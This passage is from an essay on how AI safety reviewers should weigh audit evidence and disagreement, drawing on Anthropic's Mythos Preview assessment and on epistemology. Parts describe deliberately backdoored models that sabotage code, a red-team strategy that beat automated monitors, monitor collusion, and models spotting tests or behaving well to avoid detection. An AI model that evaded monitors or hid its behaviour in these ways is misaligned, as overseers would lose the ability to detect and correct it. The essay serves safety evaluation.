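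Alexa Pan analysed the report for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, in July 2026. She largely accepted the conclusion, but mainly because her prior was low, and she questioned how reliably Anthropic's assessment would detect a misaligned model. Her position resembles the top right cell of the table, although the numbers there are invented. In that cell, the audit lowers a reader's estimate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If the audit turned out to be worthless, the estimate would rise only back to 1 percent.

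In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi also largely sided with Anthropic, but he put more weight on the tests. He thought a severe problem would be very hard to hide from so many tests under different conditions. He also thought that fairly simple strategies would get a misaligned model through all of them, if it settled on one during training without anybody noticing. Pan and thezvi accept much the same conclusion, but new information could easily lead them to disagree. A serious flaw in the tests should worry him more than her, whereas a reason to expect misalignment in the next model would undermine her main ground for confidence.

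Anthropic's case for a low prior on misalignment rests mostly on its earlier models. It believes they were too poor at concealment to hide consistent bad goals through heavy use, so the absence of warning signs suggests that its training methods don't tend to produce such goals. Its researchers also tried to train misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to the normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. Anthropic discounts both arguments because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than previous releases and the experiments used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4. A careful reviewer could reasonably discount them further.

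It is hard to tell how much the alignment assessment changed Anthropic's mind. Before considering it, the company had "moderate confidence", based on its priors and what it saw in training, that the model would not be inclined to attempt any of the harms. After considering it, the company again had "moderate confidence". That phrase is broad enough to cover a large update, and the assessment also found some reckless behaviour, which would have lowered the company's confidence. Still, a reader who suspects that the conclusion rests mostly on Anthropic's earlier view will find little evidence here against that suspicion.

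There is better evidence about the detection rate. Anthropic has tested its audits on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. It reports that the audits succeeded in every exercise except the latest. In that one, the auditors missed a model that researchers had trained to put bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file.

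Novak and Bell could calculate very different detection rates from this record. Novak might count every model that Anthropic had trained to be misaligned: one version of Claude Haiku 3.5, four of Sonnet 4, three of Sonnet 4.5 and the latest one. The auditors caught eight of these nine, or 89 percent. Bell might count only the models that researchers had tried hard to make difficult to catch, because those are the ones that worry her. There were two, the Haiku model, which human investigators caught, and the latest one, which went undetected, so her rate is 50 percent. Both samples are tiny. In a related experiment, an automated auditor working alone identified 7 out of 10 models that had only been instructed to behave oddly, so 70 percent is also defensible.

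Anthropic has a reasonable reply to Bell. Nobody at the company currently uses its models in the way that triggers the latest model's sabotage, so a real model with that flaw would do no harm until working practices changed. Anthropic's monitoring also caught the sabotage when it occurred. If the reply is right, Bell should ask how often the auditors and the monitors would both miss a fault that matters in practice, which can't be worked out from a tally of audited models.

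### When does a second test help?

After one clean audit, Bell puts the chance that Heron has a fault at 11 percent. A second team, which would also find half of all faults, then examines Heron and finds nothing. If the second team's chance of success doesn't depend on what the first team missed, Bell halves her odds again, which lowers her estimate to about 6 percent. If the second team only repeats the first team's tests, it will miss whatever the first team missed, and her estimate stays at 11 percent.

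A detection rate of 50 percent can mean that each audit has an even chance of finding any given fault, or that half of all possible faults are easy to find and this sort of audit can't find the rest. After one clean audit, Bell's estimate is 11 percent on either assumption. After ten, it should be about 0.02 percent on the first assumption and still 11 percent on the second.

Most pairs of tests probably fall somewhere in between. Bell needs to know what share of the faults missed by the first team the second team would find. If it would find one in five, her estimate drops from 11 to 9 percent. She can't work out that share from the second team's overall detection rate, which is the figure a developer is more likely to report.

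Audits done by AI models can easily share a blind spot. Anthropic used Claude models to grade, monitor and score Mythos Preview, and considered whether those models might help it hide evidence of misalignment. Anthropic thought this unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they had picked without relying on model scores, and did not see many important misses. They also ran some small tests in which a model acting as monitor had a reason to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. They saw nothing concerning, although Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading in those tests too. Graders from the same family could also miss the same things without colluding, because they learned from similar data.

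An attack on Anthropic's monitoring system shows that two safeguards can share a weakness. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get harmful actions past the automated monitors. The best strategy almost always beat both the original monitor and an improved version that reasons before giving its verdict. The improved monitor stopped more of the weaker strategies, but against the best one, running both monitors would be hardly better than running either alone. Anthropic responds that Mythos Preview doesn't know about the weakness and probably couldn't find it unaided. Bell's estimate of the detection rate therefore also has to depend on how clever she thinks the model is.

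thezvi's argument is strongest if the tests would fail for unrelated reasons. A model that could tell when it was being tested might pass all of them, and that possibility limits what anyone can infer from the number of tests.

### What can a run of clean trials show?

The 200 failed break-in attempts with Heron were strong evidence against a success rate above about 1.5 percent. That figure comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* trials without a harmful outcome, the rate of harmful outcomes is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence.

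The rule generalises the earlier calculation for Heron. If each trial fails with probability *q*, setting (1 − *q*)ⁿ equal to 5 percent gives a *q* of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

The 95 percent describes the procedure. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a clean run this long would happen less than one time in 20. A reviewer again needs a prior to say how probable it is that the rate is below 3/*n*. Someone who first considered every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely would get nearly the same bound, but that would be a strange prior for most catastrophes.

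The rule also assumes the trials are independent and resemble real use. If Heron's 200 attempts came from 20 people who each tried one plan ten times, the developer has closer to 20 trials, and the bound rises from 1.5 percent to about 15 percent. Differences between testing and real use are harder to fix. If 1 percent of customers will use Heron in a way nobody tested, even a million clean trials are consistent with harm in every one of those cases, so the bound on the overall rate cannot fall below 1 percent. The model that Anthropic's auditors missed had a flaw of this kind, because its bad behaviour began only after several sessions with a shared memory file.

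A model that recognises tests can behave differently in them than in real use. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for reading Mythos Preview's internal activity indicated that it suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from behavioural testing, without writing its suspicion down. If those transcripts were a random sample and told us nothing, the bound from the remaining trials would be about 4.2/*n* instead of 3/*n*, a modest loss. But they are unlikely to be random. A scenario that offers a model a chance to do something terrible is probably easier to recognise as a test than a routine coding task is, so the trials that matter most may be the least trustworthy.

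Anthropic relies mainly on records of real work inside the company and calls them "inherently immune" to this problem. It concedes that such records contain fewer strange and extreme situations than its tests do. It also acknowledges elsewhere in the report that the records could miss a misaligned model that decides it can't risk getting caught and behaves well in real work for months. The company thinks this is very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because it would have expected to see some earlier, clumsier failures.

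Anthropic's researchers also tried suppressing the internal signals associated with suspecting a test. This made the model modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Novak could take this as a sign that the model had little to hide. Bell could reply that the technique may not work on a model that is hiding something. Anthropic admits that it has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably reveal such a model, and it didn't use the technique in its most realistic audits. Here, too, Novak and Bell accept the observation but disagree about how likely it would have been if something were wrong.

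### Would comparing estimates be enough?

We might hope that Novak and Bell would agree if they talked for long enough. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that they must agree under certain conditions. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. "Common knowledge" means that both know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

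The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that, by common knowledge, contains the truth. Novak's probability for a fault must be the same everywhere in that set, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of a fault given the set is an average of his probabilities across it, so it equals that same number. The same reasoning applies to Bell's number. Because they started with the same prior, the probability of a fault given the set is the same for both, so their two numbers must be equal.

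Two reviewers can know each other's probability estimates and still disagree, as Aumann's counterexample shows when applied to Heron. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, and Heron has a fault in situations 1 and 4. The truth is situation 1. Novak knows only that it is 1 or 2, so he puts the probability of a fault at one-half. Bell knows only that it isn't 4, so she puts it at one-third. Each can work out the other's estimate, and they still differ. They reach agreement if they announce their estimates in turn. Bell says one-third, and Novak stays at one-half. In situation 3, he would have known only that it was 3 or 4, and Bell's answer would have ruled out 4 and lowered his estimate to zero. Since he didn't change his estimate, Bell can rule out situation 3, and she moves to one-half as well.

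Agreement of this kind doesn't guarantee that the two reviewers have made good use of their evidence. Suppose Heron has a fault exactly when two settings match, and each setting is equally likely to be on or off, regardless of the other. Novak inspects one and Bell inspects the other. Whatever they find, both put the chance of a fault at 50 percent, and telling each other their estimates doesn't change them. If they shared their notes, they would know for certain whether Heron has the fault.

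Reviewers of AI systems seldom meet Aumann's conditions:

- **A common prior.** Novak started at 1 percent and Bell at 20, so the theorem doesn't apply to them at all. Aumann himself noted that people who respect each other often disagree about probabilities, though he thought they might just suspect each other of systematic bias. (Whether reasonable people can start from different priors is a separate dispute.)
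- **Common knowledge of the estimates.** Reviewers would have to state numbers and believe each other. "Moderate confidence" and "very low" are not numbers, and an outsider may wonder whether a developer's employee is giving a frank estimate.
- **Known sources of information.** The two needn't have the same evidence, but each must know what kinds of evidence the other could have received and how the other would respond to it.

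Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its report, for security and commercial reasons, but made them available to an internal review team and some external reviewers. In principle, an outsider who knew how those reviewers reasoned could learn something about the hidden passages from their estimates alone. One of Aumann's examples shows why this is difficult in practice. Two people who start out thinking every possible bias of a coin equally likely toss it separately. One then estimates the chance of heads at two-thirds, and the other at one-third. If each knows that the other tossed it once, both move to one-half. But three heads in four tosses would also give an estimate of two-thirds, so if neither knows how often the other tossed the coin, neither knows at first how far to move. With identical priors, further rounds of exchanging estimates would still bring them together.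 A reviewer who sees only a colleague's verdict, with no further rounds, can't tell how much evidence is behind it.

### Would more evidence be enough?

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about people who have different priors and see the same evidence. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* contains a full statement and proof. Suppose two people watch the same endless stream of data. Call their probabilities over all possible streams *P* and *Q*, and suppose that anything with probability zero under *P* also has probability zero under *Q*. Then, with probability 1 according to *Q*, their forecasts of the entire future converge, meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. If the condition also holds in the other direction, so that neither person rules out anything the other considers possible, both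 assign probability 1 to this convergence.

Vovk (2023) proved in *Convergence of opinions* that if two forecasters keep issuing probabilities for the infinite future, either their forecasts converge or at least one forecaster ends up discredited.

Neither result guarantees that this will happen soon. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic who began by giving a coin an 11 percent chance of heads and an optimist who gave it 89 percent. The coin landed heads 65 percent of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss were only about one percentage point apart, but the largest gap in their forecasts of the whole future was still 23 points. (Because the simulation fixed the coin's bias in advance, the convergence here strictly follows from a different theorem.) A developer can toss a coin 600 times in an afternoon, but serious failures of AI systems are rare enough that reviewers might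 wait years for a handful of informative events.

The condition about ruling things out is stricter than it sounds. Suppose Novak is certain that 1 percent of new models have a serious fault, Bell is certain that the figure is 20 percent, and both treat each model as independent of the others. Both consider any finite record possible. Yet each gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that the other expects, so the largest gap between their forecasts stays at 100 percent however many models they see. They can converge only if they are open to changing their minds about the rate.

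The reviewers also need to see the same stream of evidence, but the redactions in Anthropic's report prevent that for some readers. And they need to agree about how evidence on one model bears on the next, a question that every new release raises again. The theorem allows the system to change, but only if the reviewers' probabilities cover every change. All the severe incidents that Anthropic found with Mythos Preview involved earlier versions, before some of its most effective training changes. Novak might consider those incidents no longer relevant, while Bell might see them as a warning about what the same process could produce again.

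The theorem also applies to forecasts of what people will observe, not to beliefs about a hidden fault. Suppose Novak thinks that 10 percent of possible faults are invisible to audits, and Bell thinks that half are. After a long run of clean audits, both will be nearly certain that the next audit will be clean too, so their forecasts will have merged as Blackwell and Dubins would predict. But Novak still puts the chance of a hidden fault at 0.1 percent and Bell still puts it at 11 percent, because neither expects an audit to reveal the faults that remain. If the data also included Heron's behavior in real use, a fault that audits miss might eventually appear and bring their beliefs together, but only after it had done some damage.

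Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved a stronger result in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. Earlier results had assumed that people know how likely each signal is if a given claim is true. If they are even slightly unsure about this, their beliefs can still differ substantially after infinitely many signals. In an AI review, people are usually much more than slightly unsure about the detection rate. Another hundred clean audits of Heron would do nothing to resolve the disagreement between Novak and Bell. They would learn more if the developer planted a few faults of the kind that Bell considers invisible and asked the auditors to find them.

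## When is disagreement about the evidence reasonable?

After a clean audit, Bell puts the chance of a hidden fault in Heron at about 11 percent and Novak puts it at about 0.1 percent. Most of that gap comes from their priors, and Bayes' rule can't show either of them that the other's prior is wrong. One of them may have made a mistake, or it may be that neither has and the evidence allows both opinions. A review panel would want to know which, because it could spend a long time looking for a mistake that doesn't exist.

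### Can one body of evidence justify two opinions?

According to the uniqueness thesis, only one degree of confidence in a claim is rational on a given body of evidence. Permissivists think that several are sometimes rational. Kelly (2010) points out in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that uniqueness is demanding for anyone who reasons with probabilities, because it implies a single rational prior. At least one of Novak and Bell would then have had an irrational prior before the auditors arrived. Even Bayesians who think that rationality rules out many priors usually don't claim that it leaves only one. If it did, perfectly rational reviewers would always have the common prior that Aumann's theorem requires.

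Permissivists often start from examples. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, uses one from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, in which palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs and it seems wrong to infer that some of them must be irrational. Alvin Goldman points out that people rarely share all their evidence, since each has a lifetime of other experience. Schoenfield replies that the relevant evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers, which are easy to share. If everything else a person had seen counted too, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence than a philosopher who has shopped at more grocery stores.

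Goldman's point applies more strongly in AI reviews. A security engineer who has spent ten years responding to break-ins knows things about attackers that aren't in the file but are clearly relevant to Heron. So some reviewers who seem to be interpreting the same evidence differently are probably relying on different evidence, and the panel should ask the engineer to describe what she has seen.

Permissivists also argue that uniqueness requires an implausible precision. Schoenfield asks how many black ravens a person must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. If uniqueness is true, there is an exact number, and one raven fewer isn't enough. For Heron, some exact number of failed break-ins, perhaps 187, would justify believing that the assistant gives novices little help, and 186 would not. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried and failed to find principles that would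 fix such numbers. Horowitz's *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”* discusses another argument for permissivism, based on William James's remark that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. If there is more than one rational way to weigh those goals, a bold reviewer and a cautious one might both be rational.

Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) gives the best-known argument for uniqueness. Suppose the evidence on Heron makes it rational to believe that the assistant is safe and equally rational to believe that it isn't. Bell could study the file for a month, or she could randomly take one of two pills, one that would make her believe the assistant is safe and one that would make her believe it isn't. If both beliefs are rational, it is hard to see why studying the file is a better way to find out the truth.

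Schoenfield answers that people assess evidence by their own standards, meaning roughly how they form opinions from evidence, and that they expect those standards to lead them to the truth. Bell should refuse the pill because it might leave her with a belief that her standards don't support, or change those standards. She can't defend her standards without relying on them, but someone who believes in uniqueness has the same problem. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, thinks this reply fails and that permissivists need a different one.

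Schoenfield grants that studying the evidence and taking a pill may look equally good from a neutral standpoint. The official deciding about Heron doesn't share either reviewer's standards, so if both reviewers are rational, choosing between them is a little like choosing a pill. If a developer picks its own reviewer and knows her standards, it may in effect be picking the verdict.

Defenders of uniqueness can still explain why reasonable people seem to disagree. *New argument for uniqueness about evidential support* lists three possible explanations: the people have different evidence, one of them has made a mistake, or the single rational attitude is an imprecise one that covers both opinions. If the rational answer about Heron is "somewhere between 0.1 and 11 percent", defenders of uniqueness and permissivists differ little. Schoenfield suggests in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism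 Debate?* that on some views their dispute is close to merely verbal.

A panel doesn't have to settle whether permissivism is true, because even if a single correct prior for faults in new AI models exists, nobody knows how to demonstrate what it is. But permissivism doesn't make every prior acceptable. If Novak had started with a prior of one in a billion, Bell could fairly ask what Novak knows about new models that could support that figure.

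### What should a reviewer do when a peer disagrees?

Whether Novak and Bell can both be rational is a separate question from what they should do once they learn that they disagree. In influential 2007 papers, Adam Elga and David Christensen favour conciliation, which means moving towards the other person's opinion. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends splitting a restaurant bill evenly each work out the share in their head. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been equally reliable in the past, so each should become much less confident in their own figure.

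Elga's rule is to ask how likely you would have thought, before the argument began, that you would be right if the two of you disagreed. Suppose Novak and Bell each judge four out of five such files correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of them is right. Before they answered, the chance that only Bell would be right was 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent, and the chance that only Novak would be right was the same, so once they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. This leads to what Kelly calls the equal weight view, on which each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own.

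Kelly thinks the equal weight view is false because it leaves out the evidence that the two people were arguing about. Suppose Novak is 80 percent confident that Heron gives novices little help, and Bell is 20 percent confident. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50 percent. Suppose also that Bell read the file correctly and Novak badly overestimated what the failed attempts show. It seems strange that both should still move equally far. Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, counts both the file and the fact that two competent people read it differently. On this view, both reviewers should end up between 20 and 50 percent, so Novak should move further than Bell. Kelly gives no formula for the exact figure.

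He also describes a case that should worry anyone who appoints a panel of like-minded people. Two peers misread evidence that supports only 30 percent confidence in a claim. One arrives at 70 percent and the other at 90. They meet and settle on 80. On the equal weight view, 80 percent is now the reasonable level of confidence for them to hold, even though they have only averaged two misreadings of the evidence.

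Kelly doesn't think that Bell can ignore Novak, even if Bell is right. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to one colleague after another, all of whom independently call it unsound. She should become less sure of it, because their verdicts are evidence that she has made an error, even though she hasn't. As more peers independently agree, their opinions count for more, and they can eventually outweigh the original evidence almost entirely. Their opinions count for less if the peers influenced one another, which is likely if they trained in the same places and read the same papers.

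A supporter of conciliation can object that Kelly's advice is hard to follow. Novak and Bell each think they read the file correctly, so each will conclude that the other should revise their judgment more. Kelly accepts that nobody has a "God's eye point of view", but he denies that good and bad reasoning deserve equal trust just because they feel the same to the person reasoning. The equal weight view also has a problem. Philosophers who are peers disagree about it, so by their own rule its supporters should be less than certain of it. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* argues that the view's advice then becomes incoherent.

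In a safety review, whether averaging is reasonable depends on who does it. Kelly agrees that someone who knows only that two equally well-informed people gave 20 and 80 percent can reasonably settle on 50. A decision-maker who can't check the technical work is in roughly that position. Novak and Bell can check it, so they should re-examine the file rather than average their estimates. If they average before reporting, the decision-maker also won't learn how far apart they were.

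Averaging is less neutral than it looks when the risks are small, because the result can depend heavily on the method. The ordinary average of Novak's 0.1 percent and Bell's 11 percent is about 5.6 percent. Averaging their odds on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.1 percent. An official who would tolerate a 2 percent chance of a fault would reject Heron using the first method and approve it using the second.

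### Who counts as a peer?

Kelly's peers have the same evidence and about the same general ability to assess it. Reviewers of AI systems rarely match that description across a whole safety case. Suppose Novak works in network security and Bell in machine learning. They disagree about whether the practice networks were as hard to break into as real ones. If Novak gets such questions right 95 percent of the time and Bell 70 percent, the chance that he is the one who is right is

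(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 89 percent

Bell should largely defer to him on this question, and he should largely defer to her on whether Heron recognised the tests and held back. They are not peers on either question, although an outsider might call them equally qualified to review the case.

Counting final verdicts can therefore mislead. Suppose a safety engineer, Hughes, joins the review, and the case needs three premises: Heron did not hold back, the practice networks were realistic, and the assistant's limits and the monitoring team together keep break-ins rare. Hughes doubts the premise about machine learning, Bell doubts the one about networks, and Novak doubts the one about the whole system, so all three reject the case. But the person who knows most about each premise accepts it, so if everyone deferred to the specialist, all three would accept the case. If instead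 each reviewer doubts the premise in their own field, all three still reject the case, but the developer now has a serious problem with every premise.

Deference doesn't help with premises that belong to no single field. Whether a model that fails a test will also fail in deployment is a question that falls partly within each of the three specialists' fields, and nobody has a long record of answering such questions correctly. Kelly remarks that track records are much easier to find for weather forecasts than for metaphysics, and judgements about rare catastrophes are closer to metaphysics in this respect.

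Without track records, people tend to judge one another by whether they agree on related questions. Elga allows this when a dispute is connected to many others. A reviewer who considers scheming far-fetched may then discount a colleague who takes it seriously, and the colleague may do the same, so neither ever regards someone who disagrees as a peer. That seems too convenient, and a panel could at least ask its members to say who is best placed to judge each premise before they find out how anyone has answered.

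### Why do reasonable people differ about facts?

Vallier, in *The Why and How of Reasonable Disagreement*, describes disputes in which people on both sides are adequately informed, reflective and sincere, and bear each other no ill will. The political philosopher John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), tried to explain why such disputes last. He called the causes the "burdens of judgement" and listed six. He was mainly interested in religious and moral disagreement among citizens, but four of the six also apply to factual questions:

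- The evidence is complex and conflicting. Heron failed 200 break-ins, but one tester did get hold of an employee's password.
- People who agree on what is relevant may give it different weight. Novak and Bell both think that two-hour attempts are a limitation, and she thinks it is a bigger one.
- Concepts are vague in hard cases. DeepMind and its reviewers never shared a definition of "severe harm".
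- People's whole experience of life affects how they assess evidence, and no two people have had the same experience.

The other two concern conflicts between values and the limited range of values that any set of institutions can accommodate. They bear on whether a risk is acceptable rather than how large it is.

The burdens of judgment are less severe for factual questions than for religious ones. A panel can often deal with vagueness by writing a definition, and it can reduce conflict in the evidence by ordering longer tests. Differences in how reviewers weigh the evidence, and in the experience they bring to it, are harder to resolve, but they too can shrink when a reviewer can explain which past case she has in mind. A panel should therefore try these remedies before it declares a disagreement reasonable.

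Rawls's list also explains disagreement without showing that any particular opinion is justified. A reviewer's years at a company that never had an accident may well explain his optimism, but they don't make it a good guide to a new kind of model.

### Should a panel aim for consensus?

Consensus is useful because a decision-maker can act on it and because people who have to reach agreement must listen to each other's reasons. If Kelly is right about independent peers, their agreement is also evidence in its own right, though its strength depends on why they agree.

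Boaz Miller's 2013 paper, *When is consensus knowledge based?*, points out that researchers may agree because they share a bias or are fighting a common opponent. He argues that we should trust a consensus if knowledge is the best explanation for it, and he gives three conditions that make this likely. The researchers should share standards of evidence, so that they mean the same thing when they say they agree. Their agreement should rest on several lines of evidence that seem to converge. And they should come from different social backgrounds, so that a shared prejudice is less likely to explain their agreement.

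Panels reviewing frontier AI would face three problems. A machine learning researcher may treat a good benchmark score as strong evidence, while a safety engineer wants to know how often the component fails. Several lines of evidence may count as only one if the same model graded all the tests. The people who know enough about frontier models to review them often know each other, and many have worked for the same few organisations.

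In *Groupthink versus the Wisdom of Crowds* (2006), Miriam Solomon raises a more basic worry, that pressure to agree can lead members of a group to keep relevant information to themselves. She values dissent because dissenters often hold data or insights that the group would otherwise lose, whereas John Stuart Mill valued it because it provokes discussion. She thinks combining people's separate judgements can work better than having them talk until they agree. In Heron's case, perhaps only the reviewer who read the testers' notes knows about the stolen password. If she gives way for the sake of unanimity, the panel's conclusion will omit both her objection and the password.

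Combining separate judgements also has a drawback. If Hughes has simply misread a chart, his mistake stays in the average, even though five minutes of conversation would have corrected it. A sensible compromise is for reviewers to write down their judgements before they talk and again afterwards, and to keep both sets.

In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), John Beatty and Alfred Moore object to unanimity as a standard. If the public trusts experts only when they all agree, the experts have a reason to hide their disagreements. Beatty and Moore think a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that a minority whom the others can't easily dismiss improves that quality. They recommend "deliberative acceptance", in which members agree to let a position stand as the group's, and the group reports accurately who still disagrees. Bell could let the panel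 recommend releasing Heron because her colleagues had taken her objections seriously, and the panel would report that she remained unpersuaded.

The dissenter may be the best judge of whether a panel deliberated well. A panel that outvoted Bell without understanding her argument would probably believe it had treated her fairly. Her consent should therefore cover both the panel's conclusion and its description of her objection.

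### How can a reviewer accept what she doubts?

Bell lets a conclusion stand that she doesn't believe. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), explains why this need not be dishonest. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in some context. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial, whatever she feels about it.

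People can choose to accept a claim for a particular purpose, even though they usually can't choose to believe it. Bell can't lower her 11 percent to 1 percent on someone's orders, but she can decide to treat Heron as free of faults for a three-month trial with 50 customers, whose code other people will check. She doesn't have to accept the same claim when the developer asks whether it can release Heron to everyone and dismiss the monitoring team. Her acceptance is honest as long as she says what it is for and doesn't let others cite it as evidence of what she believes. How much doubt is compatible with accepting a claim depends on what is at stake, and judging that involves values as well as facts.

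Cohen also thought that people who accept some premises commit themselves to accepting what follows from them, but that people who merely believe the premises make no such commitment. This matters for deductive safety cases like those of Bloomfield and Rushby. Because small doubts add up, a reviewer might reasonably accept every premise of a long argument and so commit herself to a conclusion she is only 80 percent sure of. If she wouldn't act on an 80 percent chance that the system is safe, she should not accept the conclusion and should reconsider the premises, even though none of them looked doubtful on its own.

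A team can also come to believe what it had only accepted. After a year of treating Heron as safe, it may forget that anyone had doubts. Setting an end date for the acceptance and keeping the list of doubts with it helps prevent this.

### When does dissent become obstruction?

In a 2015 paper on climate science, *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed that dissent harms inquiry when four conditions are all met: wrongly rejecting the disputed hypothesis would probably have severe consequences, the dissenting research violates established standards, it avoids risks to producers at the public's expense, and the risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

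These conditions fit a developer's confidence better than a critic's doubt. If the hypothesis is that Heron is dangerous, the developer is the dissenter. Wrongly rejecting that hypothesis could be disastrous, and the company profits from the release while other people suffer the break-ins. The only remaining condition is whether the company's research meets accepted standards. A critic who disputes the hypothesis that Heron is safe will seldom meet the four conditions, because she is guarding against risks to the public. But critics can also be obstructive by raising a new objection whenever the developer answers an old one, and the delay may harm people who would have benefited from the system. A panel therefore needs tests that apply to both developers and critics, and three questions seem useful.

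A reviewer who disagrees with a safety case should say which premise she disputes. If she says only "I'm not comfortable with this", the developer has nothing to answer, although it may be worth helping her work out why she is uncomfortable. Similarly, a developer who calls an objection "theoretical" should have to say which part of it is false. DeepMind had itself named about half of its reviewers' doubts, but it still needed to explain to them why it thought those doubts were too small to matter.

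**What evidence would change your verdict?** Bell might say that she would accept the claim about hidden faults if the auditors found nine out of ten faults that the developer had planted. A critic may also answer that no feasible test would be enough, as DeepMind's reviewers came close to doing. That can be reasonable, but it is an objection to deploying any system of this kind, and the critic should say so instead of asking for one more experiment. The developer has a similar problem if no result could overturn its claim of safety. If the company would have released Heron whatever the audit found, the clean audit played no part in its decision.

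**Do you apply the same standard to both conclusions?** A reviewer can do so and still respond more strongly to bad results than to good ones. Suppose an audit finds half of all real faults and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of sound models. If Bell starts with a 20 percent estimate that the model has a fault, a clean audit should lower it to about 12 percent and an alarm should raise it to about 71 percent. Both figures come from the same assumptions about the audit, though the developer may complain that she takes bad news far more seriously than good news. She would be applying a double standard if she ignored a clean result because audits are unreliable and then treated an alarm from the same audit as proof, as would a developer that counted a clean audit as strong evidence and dismissed an alarm as noise. Asking both of them before the audit what their estimates would be after each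 result makes such inconsistency easier to catch.

People with a strong motive can still answer all three questions well. A developer usually has more staff, more data and better access than its critics, so it can answer fluently, and it can offer to be bound by tests it expects to pass. An outside critic may be unable to name the faulty premise because the developer has redacted it. The developer is then responsible for her vagueness, and the panel should get her access to the redacted material before judging her objection.

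Motives still deserve some attention, and Schoenfield's work suggests how much. She compares two people who learn about the causes of their beliefs. One solves a logic problem, then discovers that somebody may have slipped her a drug that distorts reasoning. She should lose confidence, because her belief may well be irrational. The other learns that he believes in God only because of the community he grew up in. Schoenfield thinks he needn't lose much confidence if the evidence permits both belief and disbelief and his community gave him one of several rational ways of assessing it.

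A reviewer's professional training resembles the community. Bell worries about models that hide their abilities partly because she trained in machine learning, but that alone is no reason for her to stop worrying. A large shareholding in the developer looks more like the drug, since people with money at stake tend to find reasons for the conclusion that makes them money. A critic's public reputation may also resemble the drug if she has spent years predicting disaster and would be embarrassed to approve a model. Neither interest shows that the person's argument is wrong, but each gives them a reason to trust their own judgement less, and gives the panel a reason to have someone without that interest check the premises the verdict depends on.

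## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Members of a panel could agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether to release it, because they differ on how much risk is acceptable. Someone has to set a limit, and for frontier AI, developers have mostly done so.

### How can one probability lead to two verdicts?

A simple rule is to go ahead if the expected loss is smaller than the benefit. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, *L* is the loss it would cause and *B* is the benefit of the release, the rule is to proceed if

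*p* × *L* < *B*, or equivalently *p* < *B* / *L*

The ratio *B*/*L* is then the risk threshold, the level of risk above which nobody should release the system.

Suppose Heron's developer has built a much more powerful version. Novak and Bell agree that releasing it would bring $1 billion in benefits and carry a 3 in 10,000 chance that somebody will use it to shut down a country's banks. Novak puts the loss from such an attack at $1 trillion, but Bell puts it at $10 trillion because she includes the years of disorder she thinks would follow.

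| | Novak | Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an attack | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Risk threshold | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected loss | $300 million | $3 billion |
| Verdict | Release | Hold back |

Bell and Novak don't need to agree on the exact loss to reach the same verdict. At this probability, the expected loss equals the benefit if an attack would cost about $3.3 trillion, so they only need to agree on whether an attack would cost more or less than that. The developer could also satisfy both of them by getting the probability below 1 in 10,000. A reduction to that level would be worth about $2 billion on Bell's figures and about $200 million on Novak's.

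Economists could help with part of this disagreement, such as how long the banks would take to recover. Other parts are about values. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) mentions how much to value a human life and future generations, and how cautious to be when uncertainty is high.

The rule also leaves out some things that matter to most people. It adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them, so it gives the same answer whether the developer's customers bear the risk or strangers do. It ignores consent, although a customer who chooses a risky product is in a different position from someone whose bank closes because of it. It also counts a permanent loss as just a larger version of one a country can recover from, although only a society that survives a disaster can change its rules afterwards. Repetition makes this worse. A 3 in 10,000 chance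 of catastrophe looks small for one release, but over a hundred such releases with independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3 percent.

If Bell tried to include all this by raising her figure for the loss, a dispute about fairness would look like a dispute about economics, and the decision-maker might send it to the wrong experts.

### Can reviewers leave the value judgements to somebody else?

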